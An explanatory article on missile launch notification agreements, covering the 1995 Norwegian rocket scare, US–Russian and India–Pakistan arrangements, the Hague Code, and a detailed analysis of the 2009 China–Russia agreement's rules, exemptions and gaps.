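# Missile launch notification between China and Russia, and why China and the United States have no such agreement

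## What is a launch notification, and why give one?

A launch notification is one government's advance notice to another of a missile or space launch, given so that the second government doesn't mistake a test for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union began exchanging these notifications during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still do. China and Russia have been required to exchange them since 2010. China and the United States have no such agreement, though the United States has sought one for more than a decade. China gave only ad hoc notices before its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Such notices are voluntary and don't commit a state to giving notice again. Some proposals on AI would have China and the United States notify each other in a similar way of large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models.

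Most of the launches in question involve ballistic missiles, which burn their engines at the start of flight and then coast along an arc to their targets. These include land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A space launch vehicle, the rocket that puts a satellite into orbit, can look much like either type in its first minutes of flight. Diplomats classify launch notification as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a state's conduct more predictable without limiting its weapons.

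### How a test can look like an attack

A state with an early-warning system can detect a launch in two ways. Satellites pick up the infrared light of the rocket's exhaust, and ground radars pick up the rocket itself once it has climbed above their horizon. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, used physics and published data to work out what each kind of sensor could detect. An American warning satellite of that time swept a line of about 6,000 detectors across the image of the earth every ten seconds. Russian satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which made a missile's plume stand out against black space and reduced false alarms from sunlight glinting off clouds. But this angle also delayed detection by roughly the first minute of flight, because a missile had to climb to between 10 and 40 km, depending on the wavelength, before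 the satellite could pick it up.

Neither kind of sensor shows what the rocket is carrying. A state may detect a launch at once and still find it hard to tell whether it is a missile test, a civilian rocket or an incoming attack (Maitre 2023, *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*). Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded Russia's radar forces in the mid-1990s, said that early in flight a civilian and a nuclear missile "look practically the same".

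A leader has very little time to settle the doubt. Forden and colleagues estimated that American submarine missiles fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them. Missiles fired from the Pacific, where the Russian network had a gap, could have arrived with no warning. In a Washington Post article that a senator placed in the Congressional Record under the heading *NATO Expansion* (1998), the journalist David Hoffman wrote that a Russian president would have about eight minutes to decide. The deadline comes from a policy called launch on warning, in which each side threatens to fire its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. A leader who wants to keep that option has to decide while the evidence is still coming in.

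### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

Just before sunrise on 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists and NASA launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was bigger than any of the 607 scientific rockets Norway had fired since 1962.

On Russian radar, the rocket looked remarkably like a Trident, the American SLBM. According to a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the first two stages dropped away too low for the radars to detect. The third burned out below the radar horizon but coasted up into view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed at which a Trident's discarded first stage would follow the missile. The fourth stage then climbed much as a Trident does on its second stage. Finally, the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does.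 Forden and colleagues thought it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm on exactly this pattern.

Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, it could still have been part of an attack. Its path crossed the route that ICBMs from the main American fields would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded the Russian radars ahead of a larger strike. Russia's satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields, but they could not watch the oceans in the same way. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its arc, before they ended the alert.

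Norway's foreign ministry had notified neighbouring countries, including Russia, in a letter on 21 December 1994. The letter named the rocket, gave a launch period from 15 January to 10 February, and listed the areas of sea where the stages would fall. Hoffman reported that it got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews, as earlier letters had. Maitre says the Russian foreign ministry failed to forward it to the services that needed it. In 2014 Krasnaya Zvezda, the Russian military's newspaper, acknowledged that Norway's official warning had come on time and that "something didn't work". The passage appears in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts.

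Even if the letter had reached the right people, it would have been of limited use. A radar crew would have had to expect the rocket on any of 27 mornings, and much of the text dealt with hazards to shipping.

Experts disagree about how close the episode came to disaster. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, announced the next day that he had for the first time used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal that links the president to the nuclear command. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger at three out of ten. He had co-written the 2000 article, which treated Yeltsin's part in the decision as a fact, but he told Russia Matters in 2020 that the alarm probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning forces. He found it plausible that officials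 had staged the briefcase scene a day later. He also pointed out that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile.

Podvig's reasons are good and draw on knowledge of how the system works, whereas the more frightening versions rely heavily on what Yeltsin said in public during an unpopular war in Chechnya. But Moscow never released the official record, so the question remains open. Either way, the incident matters for launch notification because the radars raised an alarm over a rocket that the Russian government had known about for a month.

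### Public warnings, private notices and later reports

Three sorts of message surround a launch, and people often run them together.

Notices to airmen and mariners are public safety warnings that close a stretch of air or sea for a set time. International rules on civil aviation and safety at sea oblige states to publish them. The notices need not identify the hazard, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) background note on the American–Soviet agreements. A ship's captain only needs to know to stay away, but without that detail a foreign radar crew cannot tell whether the possible hazard is a missile, a falling rocket stage or a gunnery exercise.

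A launch notification, in the strict sense, is a message from one government to another announcing a missile or space launch, usually with a time and place. Governments tend to keep these messages confidential. The India–Pakistan agreement of 2005 requires this, and the states that exchange notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code of 2002, do not publish them. The officer on duty can compare the notice with the track on the screen. If the launch point, time and heading all match, there is much less reason to alert the president. The notice cannot prove that the launch is harmless, since an attacker could send a false one, but notification does make an unannounced launch stand out.

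Reports made after a launch come too late to calm anyone during the flight, but they let the other side check whether the earlier notices were complete and accurate. The Hague Code asks for yearly launch totals. Similarly, under a United Nations convention on registering space objects, states typically send in an annual list of what they have put into orbit.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed

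The oldest rule, Article 4 of the 1971 Accident Measures Agreement, requires the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other in advance of any planned missile launch that will go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. A test from one end of the Soviet Union to the other therefore needed no notice, nor did a missile fired out to sea away from the other country. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea also required them to publish notices to airmen and mariners about hazards on the high seas. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that the United States never ratified, would have widened the rule for ICBMs but, according to FAS, left the rule for SLBMs unchanged.

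In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of every ICBM and SLBM launch, whatever its direction. The proposal stalled because Moscow would not discuss such measures apart from a full treaty on strategic weapons, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notification for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow whose translators and experts would pass messages of this kind. Then, in May 1988, the American side offered the notification rule as a separate agreement. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviet side accepted the idea on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign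 ministers signed the agreement two days later, on Tuesday, 31 May.

The text, which the federation reproduces as FAS's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), has six short articles. Each party must give at least 24 hours' notice, through the risk reduction centres, of any ICBM or SLBM launch. The notice has to contain:

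- the planned date, after which the notice stays valid for four days, so that a delay within those days or a cancellation needs no further message;
- the launch area, which for a submarine may be as vague as one quarter of an ocean, or the name of a sea or bay;
- the impact area, with coordinates, though the sender decides how large to draw it.

The vagueness was deliberate, or at least convenient, because knowing which quarter of an ocean a submarine is in is little help to anyone hunting it. The sender does not have to name the type of missile, state the purpose of the test or report afterwards. The agreement has no inspectors, but both countries watch for launches anyway and would have a fair chance of detecting an unannounced one. It has no end date, and either country can leave with twelve months' notice. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since it took effect, and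 both countries still observe it.

The 1988 agreement would not have covered the Norwegian rocket, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor an SLBM. It also did not cover shorter-range missiles. *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) cites a Pentagon official who said the 1995 scare was one of the main reasons for seeking a wider arrangement.

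As the first part of the wider plan, the United States and Russia agreed in June 2000 to build a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. There, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock and share what their countries' satellites and radars had detected, including launches by other countries. If the centre had existed in 1995, a Russian officer puzzled by a radar track could have asked an American colleague in the same building. In December 2000 the two governments added the second part, a memorandum on launch notices. It covered space launches and, as a US official described it to Bleek, ballistic missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 km. Combat launches could be exempt. Notice of space launches was the norm, but exceptions were allowed, for instance on grounds of national security. The launching country had to give notice between 24 hours and 30 days before a four-day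 launch window, and report within 48 hours after the launch. Washington and Moscow meant to open the system to other countries later.

None of it came into operation. Alberque and colleagues attribute the failure to a combination of causes. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and put missile defence ahead of joint risk reduction. Negotiators could not agree on who would pay for the centre, who would be liable for accidents and how Russia would tax it. Russia then refused to carry out the notification memorandum while the United States went ahead with missile defence plans in Europe. Talks resumed under Barack Obama but made little progress, and the two sides gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

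Alberque and colleagues conclude from this history that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. The record fits that conclusion, but it is short, and the comparison is not quite fair. The 1988 agreement was already in operation when the dispute over missile defence began, and it is easier to continue a working routine than to start a new one during a dispute. The data centre also needed a building, a budget and a legal status for foreign officers in Moscow, whereas a notice under the 1988 agreement needs only a form and a duty officer.

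### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have even less time to react to a launch than the old superpowers. When they announced in 2005 that they had the basis for a notification agreement, the defence analyst Rahul Bedi said in a report carried by SpaceWar that a missile would take three to four minutes to fly between them. They signed the agreement that October.

The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, in the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to give at least three days' notice before a five-day window in which it plans to test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile from land or sea. The countries send these notices through foreign ministries and embassies, and each must also publish notices to airmen and mariners. Unlike the 1988 agreement, this one also limits where the tests may take place. Launch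 sites must be at least 40 km from the border and from the Line of Control that divides Kashmir, and planned impact areas at least 75 km. The missile's path may not cross either line or come within 40 km of it.

The notice relies heavily on these distances because it contains few other details. The form in the annex has blanks for the names of the governments and the dates of the window. The rest is fixed wording to the effect that the launch site, impact area and trajectory respect the agreed distances. The recipient does not learn the type of missile or the place of launch.

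According to Alberque and colleagues, the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, surface-to-air missiles or anti-satellite weapons, and it covers SLBMs only when they are tested on land or from a surfaced submarine. It also lets a country fire several missiles within one window, which could raise fears that a test might be used to hide a surprise attack. In interviews with Alberque, senior officials in New Delhi and Islamabad each complained that the other side had not given required notice of some launches, including ICBM and SLBM tests. Outsiders cannot easily check these complaints because the notices are confidential.

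The worst recent incident involved a launch that notification rules did not cover. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. An agreement to give notice before tests cannot prevent an accident, but India had hotlines to Pakistan and did not use them. It acknowledged the launch 48 hours later.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

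The arrangements described so far are each between two countries. The Hague Code of Conduct, which 93 states established in November 2002, is open to any state. It is a political commitment without legal force. Subscribers promise restraint in developing ballistic missiles and send one another yearly declarations and advance notices of missile and space launches, but they do not have to reveal anything they want to keep secret. Austria runs the online platform that sends each notice to all subscribers at once. The code had 145 subscribers as of August 2026.

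The Code sets no deadline for notification, although some accounts say it requires 24 hours' warning. The text, in the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26*, says subscribers are to "exchange pre-launch notifications", which should include such information as the general class of the rocket, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), an article on nonproliferation.eu, the website devoted to the Code, likewise says that the Code encourages early notice but sets no clear deadline, and that it has no firm definition of the missiles and space rockets it covers. The article reports a joint statement of August 2026 in which the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' warning. The 1988 agreement also requires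 24 hours, which may be why some accounts attribute that figure to the Code.

Without a definition, subscribers differ in what they report. Maitre found that some send no notice for missiles with a range under 500 km, and that subscribers also differ in how they treat research rockets, the type that caused the alarm in 1995. The Code does not cover cruise missiles or drones.

The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, took years to use the Hague Code of Conduct properly. The United States signed it in 2002 but held back its notices while waiting for the bilateral system agreed with Russia in 2000, which never became ready. John Bolton, who spoke for Washington at the code's opening ceremony, also reserved the right to fire without notice in wartime. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the Americans sent none. In May 2010 the American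 government told the other members in a confidential note, quoted by The Moscow Times, that it would start sending notices. The promise covered commercial and NASA space launches and "the majority" of ICBM and SLBM launches, but the note did not make clear which ICBM and SLBM launches were excluded.

China, North Korea and Pakistan have never subscribed, and Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria are not members either. China's reasons come up later, with its reasons for refusing the United States. Only subscribers receive the notices, so China goes without them. India is a member, and Alberque and colleagues point out that China could get advance word of Indian launches just by joining.

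## What does the China–Russia agreement require?

The 2009 agreement requires China and Russia to notify each other of all space launches and of long-range ballistic missile launches in certain compass directions. The launching country must send one notice before the launch and another after it. The two governments released none of the provisions when they signed, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia Agree on Launch Notification*, and details emerged in 2010 while Russia was ratifying the agreement. Pavel Podvig summarised the main rules that year, and Alberque and colleagues have since described the agreement article by article. The two accounts agree on most points but differ on how often a government may withhold notice of a launch.

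### Which missiles count

The agreement defines a ballistic missile as one that is used to deliver a weapon, has a range of more than 2,000 km, and follows a ballistic path for most of its flight.

The first condition excludes research rockets, so this agreement would not have covered the Norwegian rocket of 1995 either, which carried instruments and never went into orbit. The third excludes cruise missiles, which fly under power, and probably also weapons that are accelerated to high speed by a rocket and then glide through the upper atmosphere for most of the way. Both countries have built gliders of this kind.

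The range condition probably matters most. Neither government has to announce a test of a missile with a range of 1,000 or 1,500 km, though such a missile could hit many Russian or Chinese cities from across their shared land border, which is more than 4,000 km long. The American–Russian memorandum of 2000 set a lower threshold of 500 km.

It is somewhat unclear whether "range" refers to how far the missile can fly or how far it flies in a given launch. Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch notification*, which relies on the Kremlin press service, describes the duty as covering missiles launched "at a range exceeding 2,000 km", which suggests the length of the flight. In the definition as Podvig quotes it, the range is the missile's own. The difference affects real tests, because an ICBM fired on a steep arc can land only 1,500 km away.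 Such a test would still count under Podvig's version, which is the safer guide because he was quoting the definition, while the press service was summarising a law.

### Half the compass each

China must give notice of missiles it fires to the west, north-west, north or north-east, and Russia must do so for missiles it fires to the north-east, east, south-east or south. If each compass point covers 45 degrees, each country has to give notice for only half of all possible headings.

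The lists reflect geography. Russia lies to China's north, and a missile flying west or north-west from eastern China may also come near Russian territory. China lies east of the launch sites in European Russia and south of Siberia. Interfax summarized the lists as covering launches "in the direction of the other party", which is nearly the wording of the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow.

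The compass lists improve on that older wording in two ways. Nobody has to argue about whether a missile was heading towards the other country, because its heading is either on the list or not. The lists also apply wherever the missile comes down, so the 2009 rule requires notice of a missile that stays inside the launching country, which the 1971 rule did not.

The lists have a gap. Russia keeps missile submarines in the Pacific, and a missile fired at Beijing from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, would fly roughly west-south-west. Russia's list includes neither west nor south-west. The omission may never matter in practice, because Russia is unlikely to test a missile on that heading, but it suggests that the negotiators had the usual test routes in mind and were not trying to cover every path between the two countries.

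### Space launches

Each country must announce every launch of a rocket used to put an object into orbit or send one further into space, whatever the launch direction. According to Alberque and colleagues, Article 3 covers space launches that third parties carry out from Chinese or Russian soil, and Article 4 covers launches that the two countries carry out from the territory of other states. Article 4 is important for Russia because it launches many of its rockets from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan.

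Podvig found no exception to the notification requirement for space launches, although there is one for missiles. The memorandum of 2000 did almost the opposite, since it let a government withhold notice of a space launch for reasons of national security. The stricter rule is little burden on China and Russia, because a space launch is hard to hide and governments usually want the world to know about a successful one.

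### What a notice says, and when

A notice must arrive between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch, and it stays valid for 14 days. The 14 days presumably run from the planned launch date, because a notice sent 30 days ahead would otherwise lapse before the launch. If bad weather or a fault delays the launch, the sender has two weeks before it needs to send a new notice. This flexibility helps the launch crew, but it makes the notice less useful to the officer watching the radar, who has to keep a notice in mind for only four days under the 1988 agreement.

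Every notice gives the category of rocket, the launch area, the date and the time. Some launches call for more:

- for a launch at sea, the quarter of the ocean or the name of the sea, a formula that Alberque and colleagues trace to the 1988 agreement;
- for a ballistic missile, the area where the sender expects it to come down, or several areas if it carries more than one warhead;
- for a space launch vehicle, the azimuth, which is the compass bearing in degrees on which the rocket sets out.

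The agreement also covers missiles fired close together. It calls launches less than five minutes apart simultaneous, and launches within an hour of each other near-simultaneous. The launching country may send one notice for the whole group, listing all the impact areas, or a separate notice for each missile. Group launches matter because several missiles rising at once look much more like the start of a war than one does. The India–Pakistan agreement has no such rule.

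The sender must report within 48 hours after a launch that it has taken place, and give the date. In a statement carried by *New Defence Order. Strategy* in December 2020, the Russian Defence Ministry described the arrangement as "mutual notification of upcoming and completed launches". The post-launch report closes a notice that might otherwise stay open for two weeks. The other side also learns from it of any launch that its own sensors missed.

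The limits of 30 days, 24 hours and 48 hours are the same as in the American–Russian memorandum of 2000, which Washington and Moscow later abandoned. The match suggests that Russian negotiators reused terms they had already worked out with the Americans.

Article 9 makes all notices confidential. As Podvig understood it, Russia may not pass China's notices on to anyone else. A Chinese notice to Russia therefore does nothing to reassure the United States, Japan or India. If the joint warning centre planned in 2000 had opened, the Russian officers there could not have shown Chinese notices to their American counterparts. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from judging how well the two countries comply. Under Article 10, the two governments must meet at least once a year to discuss how the agreement is working.

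### The right to stay silent

Article 2.5 lets each country launch some ballistic missiles without the notice the agreement normally requires. The two accounts of the agreement differ on how many.

Podvig reads the agreement as letting each country withhold notice "in exceptional cases" during the first five years, with no fixed limit, and for at most two launches a year during the next five. Alberque and colleagues say the limit was one launch in the whole of the first five years, and then two a year.

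The agreement took effect in December 2010, so the dispute concerns the years up to December 2015. After that, both accounts allow each country two launches a year without notifying the other, or ten over the second five years. In Podvig's version, the exemption narrows to this level as the two militaries get used to the system, whereas in the other version it jumps from one launch in the first five years to ten in the next five.

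Podvig's reading makes better sense of the clause. A government nervous about disclosing its missile tests would want a lot of freedom to withhold notice at first, and its partner would want that freedom to shrink over time. But the later account goes through the agreement article by article, and its number is specific enough that it probably comes from something in the text. Translation may explain the difference. Russian and Chinese have no word for "a", so a clause about withholding notice of "launch of ballistic missile" could mean one launch or any launch. This is a guess, and only the wording of Article 2.5 in the original languages would settle it.

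Each country is most likely still allowed to hold back two notices a year. Podvig described this exemption only for the agreement's original ten years, but Alberque and colleagues say that the limit of two a year applies "thereafter", without an end date. TASS's *Russia’s lower house extends ballistic missile launch notification deal with China* reports that a protocol extends the agreement until 16 December 2030, and mentions no change to its terms.

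Two exemptions a year are few compared with China's total launches. Alberque and colleagues cite a Pentagon report that China tested more ballistic missiles in 2021 than the rest of the world combined, though many of those would have had too short a range to count. But a government will naturally use its exemptions for the launches it most wants to hide, such as the first flight of a new missile, and an unfamiliar missile is also the most likely to puzzle a foreign radar crew.

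The exemption also weakens the agreement by making unannounced launches more ambiguous. Under the 1988 agreement, a Russian or American ICBM launched without notice is either a breach or something worse. An unannounced Chinese missile could also mean that Beijing has used one of its two exemptions, so Moscow could not call the missing notice a breach until the third such launch in the same year. The report due within 48 hours may help, since Alberque and colleagues describe the exemption as covering only the notice before launch. If the report is still due, the other side at least learns afterwards what it saw.

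### Six launches under the rules

Suppose China fires an ICBM from Shanxi, a province in the north, into the Taklamakan desert in the far west. China must notify Russia of the launch area and the expected impact area, because the missile can fly well over 2,000 km and its heading is on China's list. This applies even though the missile never leaves China. China would not have to notify Russia if it fired a missile with a maximum range of 1,500 km on the same heading from a site nearer the desert.

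Russia often tests ICBMs by firing them from Plesetsk, in the north-west of the country, to a range on the Kamchatka peninsula about 5,700 km away. The shortest path starts north-east, at a heading of about 36 degrees, and curves over the Arctic coast, although on a flat map the missile seems to fly east. Both headings are on Russia's list, so Russia notifies China even though the missile passes nowhere near it. Russia also notifies the United States of the same launch under the 1988 agreement.

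Russia has to notify the United States, but not China, when a Russian submarine in the Sea of Okhotsk fires a missile north-west to the test range near Arkhangelsk, on the northern coast of European Russia. The 1988 agreement with the United States covers every SLBM launch.

In September 2024, China fired an ICBM into the South Pacific. In July 2026, it fired an SLBM that came down about 300 km east of Tonga, according to a Taiwanese account cited by nonproliferation.eu. A missile fired from the Chinese coast to those waters heads east or south-east, and neither is on China's list of launch directions that require notification. Both tests therefore appear to fall outside the only launch notification agreement that China has signed.

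Article 4 leaves some doubt about whether the agreement excludes the Pacific tests. Alberque and colleagues summarise the article as covering missiles and space rockets launched anywhere in either country, or from other countries. Read alone, that wording would cover the Pacific tests. But it is hard to see why the two governments would have negotiated the lists of compass directions in Article 2 if they had no effect. The sensible reading is that Article 4 deals with where a launch takes place and leaves the lists in force.

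China must notify Russia of a space launch whatever direction the rocket flies. In 2026, for example, China owed Russia a notice when a Zhuque-2E rocket took off southwards, away from Russia, from the Jiuquan launch centre in north-west China. The rocket put a test satellite for mobile broadband into orbit about 400 km up. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a technical paper on weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth, gives the orbit's inclination (its angle to the equator) as 55 degrees.

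That notice would have told Russia a fair amount. The azimuth *A*, the latitude of the launch site *φ* and the inclination *i* are tied together by a simple formula, if one ignores the Earth's rotation:

cos *i* = cos *φ* × sin *A*

Jiuquan lies at about 41 degrees north, so a southward launch into an orbit inclined at 55 degrees needs an azimuth of roughly 130 degrees, which is south-east. A Russian analyst can calculate the inclination from the azimuth and work out which parts of the world the object will pass over. The analyst cannot determine the orbit's height or what the rocket is carrying this way.

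On 11 January 2007, before the agreement existed, China tested an anti-satellite weapon. A missile launched from or near Xichang, in the south-west of the country, released an interceptor that hit an old Chinese weather satellite at a height of about 860 km. Would the agreement require notice of a similar test today?

A government that wanted to keep an anti-satellite test quiet could argue in several ways that the agreement does not require notice. The test would not count as a space launch if the interceptor, like most of its kind, never entered orbit. It might not count as a ballistic missile launch either, because, as Podvig pointed out, one could deny that an interceptor is a means of delivering a weapon when it destroys its target by collision. The missile's range might also be too short. As a rule of thumb, a rocket that can just reach a given height can carry the same load about twice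 that distance across the Earth's surface. For a height of 860 km that comes to about 1,700 km, which is under the threshold, although the missile used in 2007 may well have been able to fly farther. Even a missile that met the definition would need a notice only if it were launched in one of the four listed directions.

An ordinary ICBM takes the shortest path to its target, but a fractional orbital bombardment system can send its weapon the long way round the Earth. It puts the weapon into orbit, or very nearly, and brings it down before it completes a full circuit, or in some designs after a few. A weapon launched south from China could cross the Antarctic, travel up the far side of the globe and reach Russia from the north, over the Arctic.

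This kind of weapon is the most serious problem for rules based on direction, and China has tested something close to it. In July 2021 it launched a glider that travelled round the world and came down in China. The Pentagon later said the glider flew about 40,000 km and for more than 100 minutes. Alberque and colleagues conclude that China could hit Russian territory with such a system even by launching it in the opposite direction. They conclude that this, along with the growing range of ordinary missiles, makes a directional rule increasingly irrelevant.

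Whether China must notify Russia of such a launch depends on whether the rocket counts as a ballistic missile or a space launch vehicle. If it is a ballistic missile, the agreement's list of launch directions applies, and a launch to the south needs no notice. It could also be argued that a glider doesn't follow a ballistic path for long enough to count as a ballistic missile. If the rocket is a space launch vehicle, China must give notice whatever the direction. But the definition requires delivering an object to orbit, and a weapon that comes down before completing one circuit may not strictly have been in orbit. When the 2021 test became public, China's foreign ministry said that it had been a routine trial of a reusable spacecraft. By that account, China should have notified Russia, but notices are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it did.

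Even a notice sent on time might not help much. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* considers what would happen if the Zhuque-2E rocket had carried weapons on the same orbit. Its path crosses Washington on the third orbit, 4.6 hours after take-off. A weapon with a braking rocket that could change its speed by 1.5 km per second would come down in 4.9 minutes, and one that could manage 2 km per second would take 3.7 minutes. The paper estimates that a single launch vehicle could carry at least ten such weapons. The same reasoning applies to any city under the orbit, including Russian ones. An accurate notice for the armed rocket could give the same category, launch area, time and azimuth as the notice for the satellite.

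Alberque and colleagues slightly overstate their case, though, when they call the directional rule irrelevant. Most tests follow the usual path, where a missile's heading is still a good guide to where it can land. By their own account, most Chinese ICBM tests head north or north-east, so the rule still covers the launches most likely to worry Russian radar crews. But it does not justify assuming that a missile launched away from Russia poses no danger to it. A rule that ignores direction, like the 1988 rule, would not depend on that assumption.

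### No inspectors, penalties or limits

The agreement relies on each government to report its own launches. Published accounts of its articles describe no inspections and no way to check a notice's accuracy other than each side's own satellites and radars. The sender doesn't have to share telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back during a test. START, the 1991 arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, required this for ICBM and SLBM launches, as Arms Control Today notes, because each side wanted to check the other's missiles against the treaty's limits.

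The China–Russia agreement does not limit how many missiles either country builds, what types it builds, or how often it tests them, so there are no limits to check. China's official media emphasized this in 2009 by contrasting the agreement with the "offensive agreements" between Russia and the United States, which cut or capped nuclear forces.

The accounts also mention no penalty for a missing or false notice. A government with a complaint can raise it at the yearly meeting or decline to renew the agreement. The China–Russia agreement lasts for ten years at a time, unlike the 1988 agreement, which continues until one side gives notice that it is leaving. Under Article 13, China and Russia must discuss an extension a year before the term ends, and the next discussion is due by December 2029.

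## How did the China–Russia agreement come about, and has it worked?

Russia asked for the agreement, and China at first refused. Vladimir Putin was still complaining about the refusal in April 2008, eighteen months before the two countries signed. Both governments have since praised the agreement and extended it to 2030. But they keep the notices secret, so outsiders can't count them or tell whether any are missing.

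### From border clashes to the agreements of 1994

For most of the Cold War, China and the Soviet Union did not warn each other of missile launches. Alberque and colleagues explain that in the 1950s they hardly needed to, because Moscow was helping China build its first missiles. Then the alliance broke down. Soviet advisers left China in 1960, the two armies fought along the border in 1969, and each side had to follow the other's tests with its own radars and satellites.

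Relations improved after 1986, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave a speech that addressed China's main grievances, including the Soviet troops near its border. He visited Beijing in 1989. Alberque and colleagues say the idea of launch notification was under discussion before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, though they cite no document for this.

Russia and China first agreed on rules for missile tests in July 1994, when their defence ministers signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China Sign Accident Agreement*, it covered accidental border crossings, the jamming of radar and radio networks, and unsanctioned missile launches.

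Moscow had signed a similar agreement with Washington in 1989 and reused the text with other countries. The version with China adds an important provision that Alberque and colleagues found in none of the others. Either country may declare a "temporarily dangerous sea area" outside territorial waters while it holds an exercise, fires live weapons or tests missiles there. It tells the other country where the area is and how long the danger will last. The other country must then keep its ships and aircraft out and not interfere with the test. If a ship or aircraft strays in, the country running the test must stop until the craft has left.

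These declarations are closer to notices to airmen and mariners than to launch notifications. A Russian officer would learn that a patch of ocean was dangerous for a few days, but not necessarily when or from where a missile would be launched. The rule also applies only at sea, and China fired no ICBM into the Pacific between 1980 and 2024. Alberque and colleagues nevertheless call the 1994 agreement a first step towards the 2009 one. That is fair insofar as both governments accepted a duty connected with missile tests, but they took another fifteen years to agree on launch notification.

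In September 1994 the two presidents also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to target each other with strategic nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the second pledge, because a missile on its launcher looks the same whatever its programmed target. That pledge is also little help to a radar officer who sees a missile rising, since the officer must still decide whether the other side has broken it.

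China and Russia then made further agreements on troops near the border. A telephone line between the two leaders opened in 1998, and one between the defence ministries opened in March 2008. Russia still had no right to advance notice of a Chinese missile test over land.

### What Putin told Bush

Alberque and colleagues say that Russia wanted an agreement because most Chinese ICBM tests flew north or north-east, towards Russian territory. They give no source for these directions, and geography makes the claim doubtful. A missile fired due north from Shanxi would leave China after a few hundred kilometres, so a long test that stays inside the country has to fly mostly east or west. The agreement's list of directions is better evidence of Russia's concerns. It covers every heading from west through north to north-east, which suggests that Russia cared about direction, even if the usual test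 path ran further west than Alberque and colleagues say.

The best evidence that Russia, rather than China, sought the agreement is the National Security Council's *Meeting with President of Russia* (2008), the White House record of a conversation between George W. Bush and Putin in Sochi on 6 April 2008. The US government declassified it in August 2025. Bush raised the danger of an event that "looks like a nuclear launch and everyone panics". Putin answered that Russia had made progress on this with the United States but had no such agreement with China. "They refuse to agree on more notification of launches," he said. He added that his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was working on it with the Chinese but that there was no document yet.

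Putin then said that American submarine missiles could reach Moscow from northern Europe in six minutes. The exchange about China takes up only a few lines of a nine-page record, which mostly concerns missile defence, NATO and Iran.

American officials wrote the record from notes of a conversation held through an interpreter, so its exact wording is weak evidence. "More notification" might mean more than the sea areas of 1994, or it might just be a note-taker's phrase. Putin may also have wanted Russia to look cooperative next to China, but he was speaking in private and had little to gain from inventing a Chinese refusal. Alberque and colleagues cite the conversation as evidence that Lavrov was working hard for an agreement but leave out the refusal, which is more surprising because China accepted within eighteen months. The conversation took place before China changed its position, so the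 record can't explain the change.

### The signing in Beijing

Alexander Kolmakov, Russia's first deputy defence minister, and Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the Chinese general staff, signed the agreement in Beijing on 13 October 2009. Putin, by then prime minister, attended with his Chinese counterpart, Wen Jiabao. The agreement got less attention than the $3.5 billion in business deals made during the same visit, according to Reuters.

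In Interfax's *Russia-China document on missile launch notification good for mutual trust*, Putin called the agreement a step towards "raising the level of trust toward each other and strengthening our strategic partnership". Alberque and colleagues note that the preamble also refers to increasing trust and does not mention the risk of nuclear war. When Russia ratified the agreement a year later, the Kremlin gave the more practical purpose of preventing "possible unclear situations".

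Much of the published comment in China came from scholars. The foreign ministry had declined to comment the day before the signing. Reuters, citing the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted Li Daguang, a military expert at China's National Defense University, as saying the agreement showed a special relationship because launches are "core state secrets rarely disclosed to other countries". Chinascope's *National Defense University Professor* summarizes a People's Daily article in which Wang Baofu, a professor at the same university, wrote that security cooperation with Russia had reached a new high.

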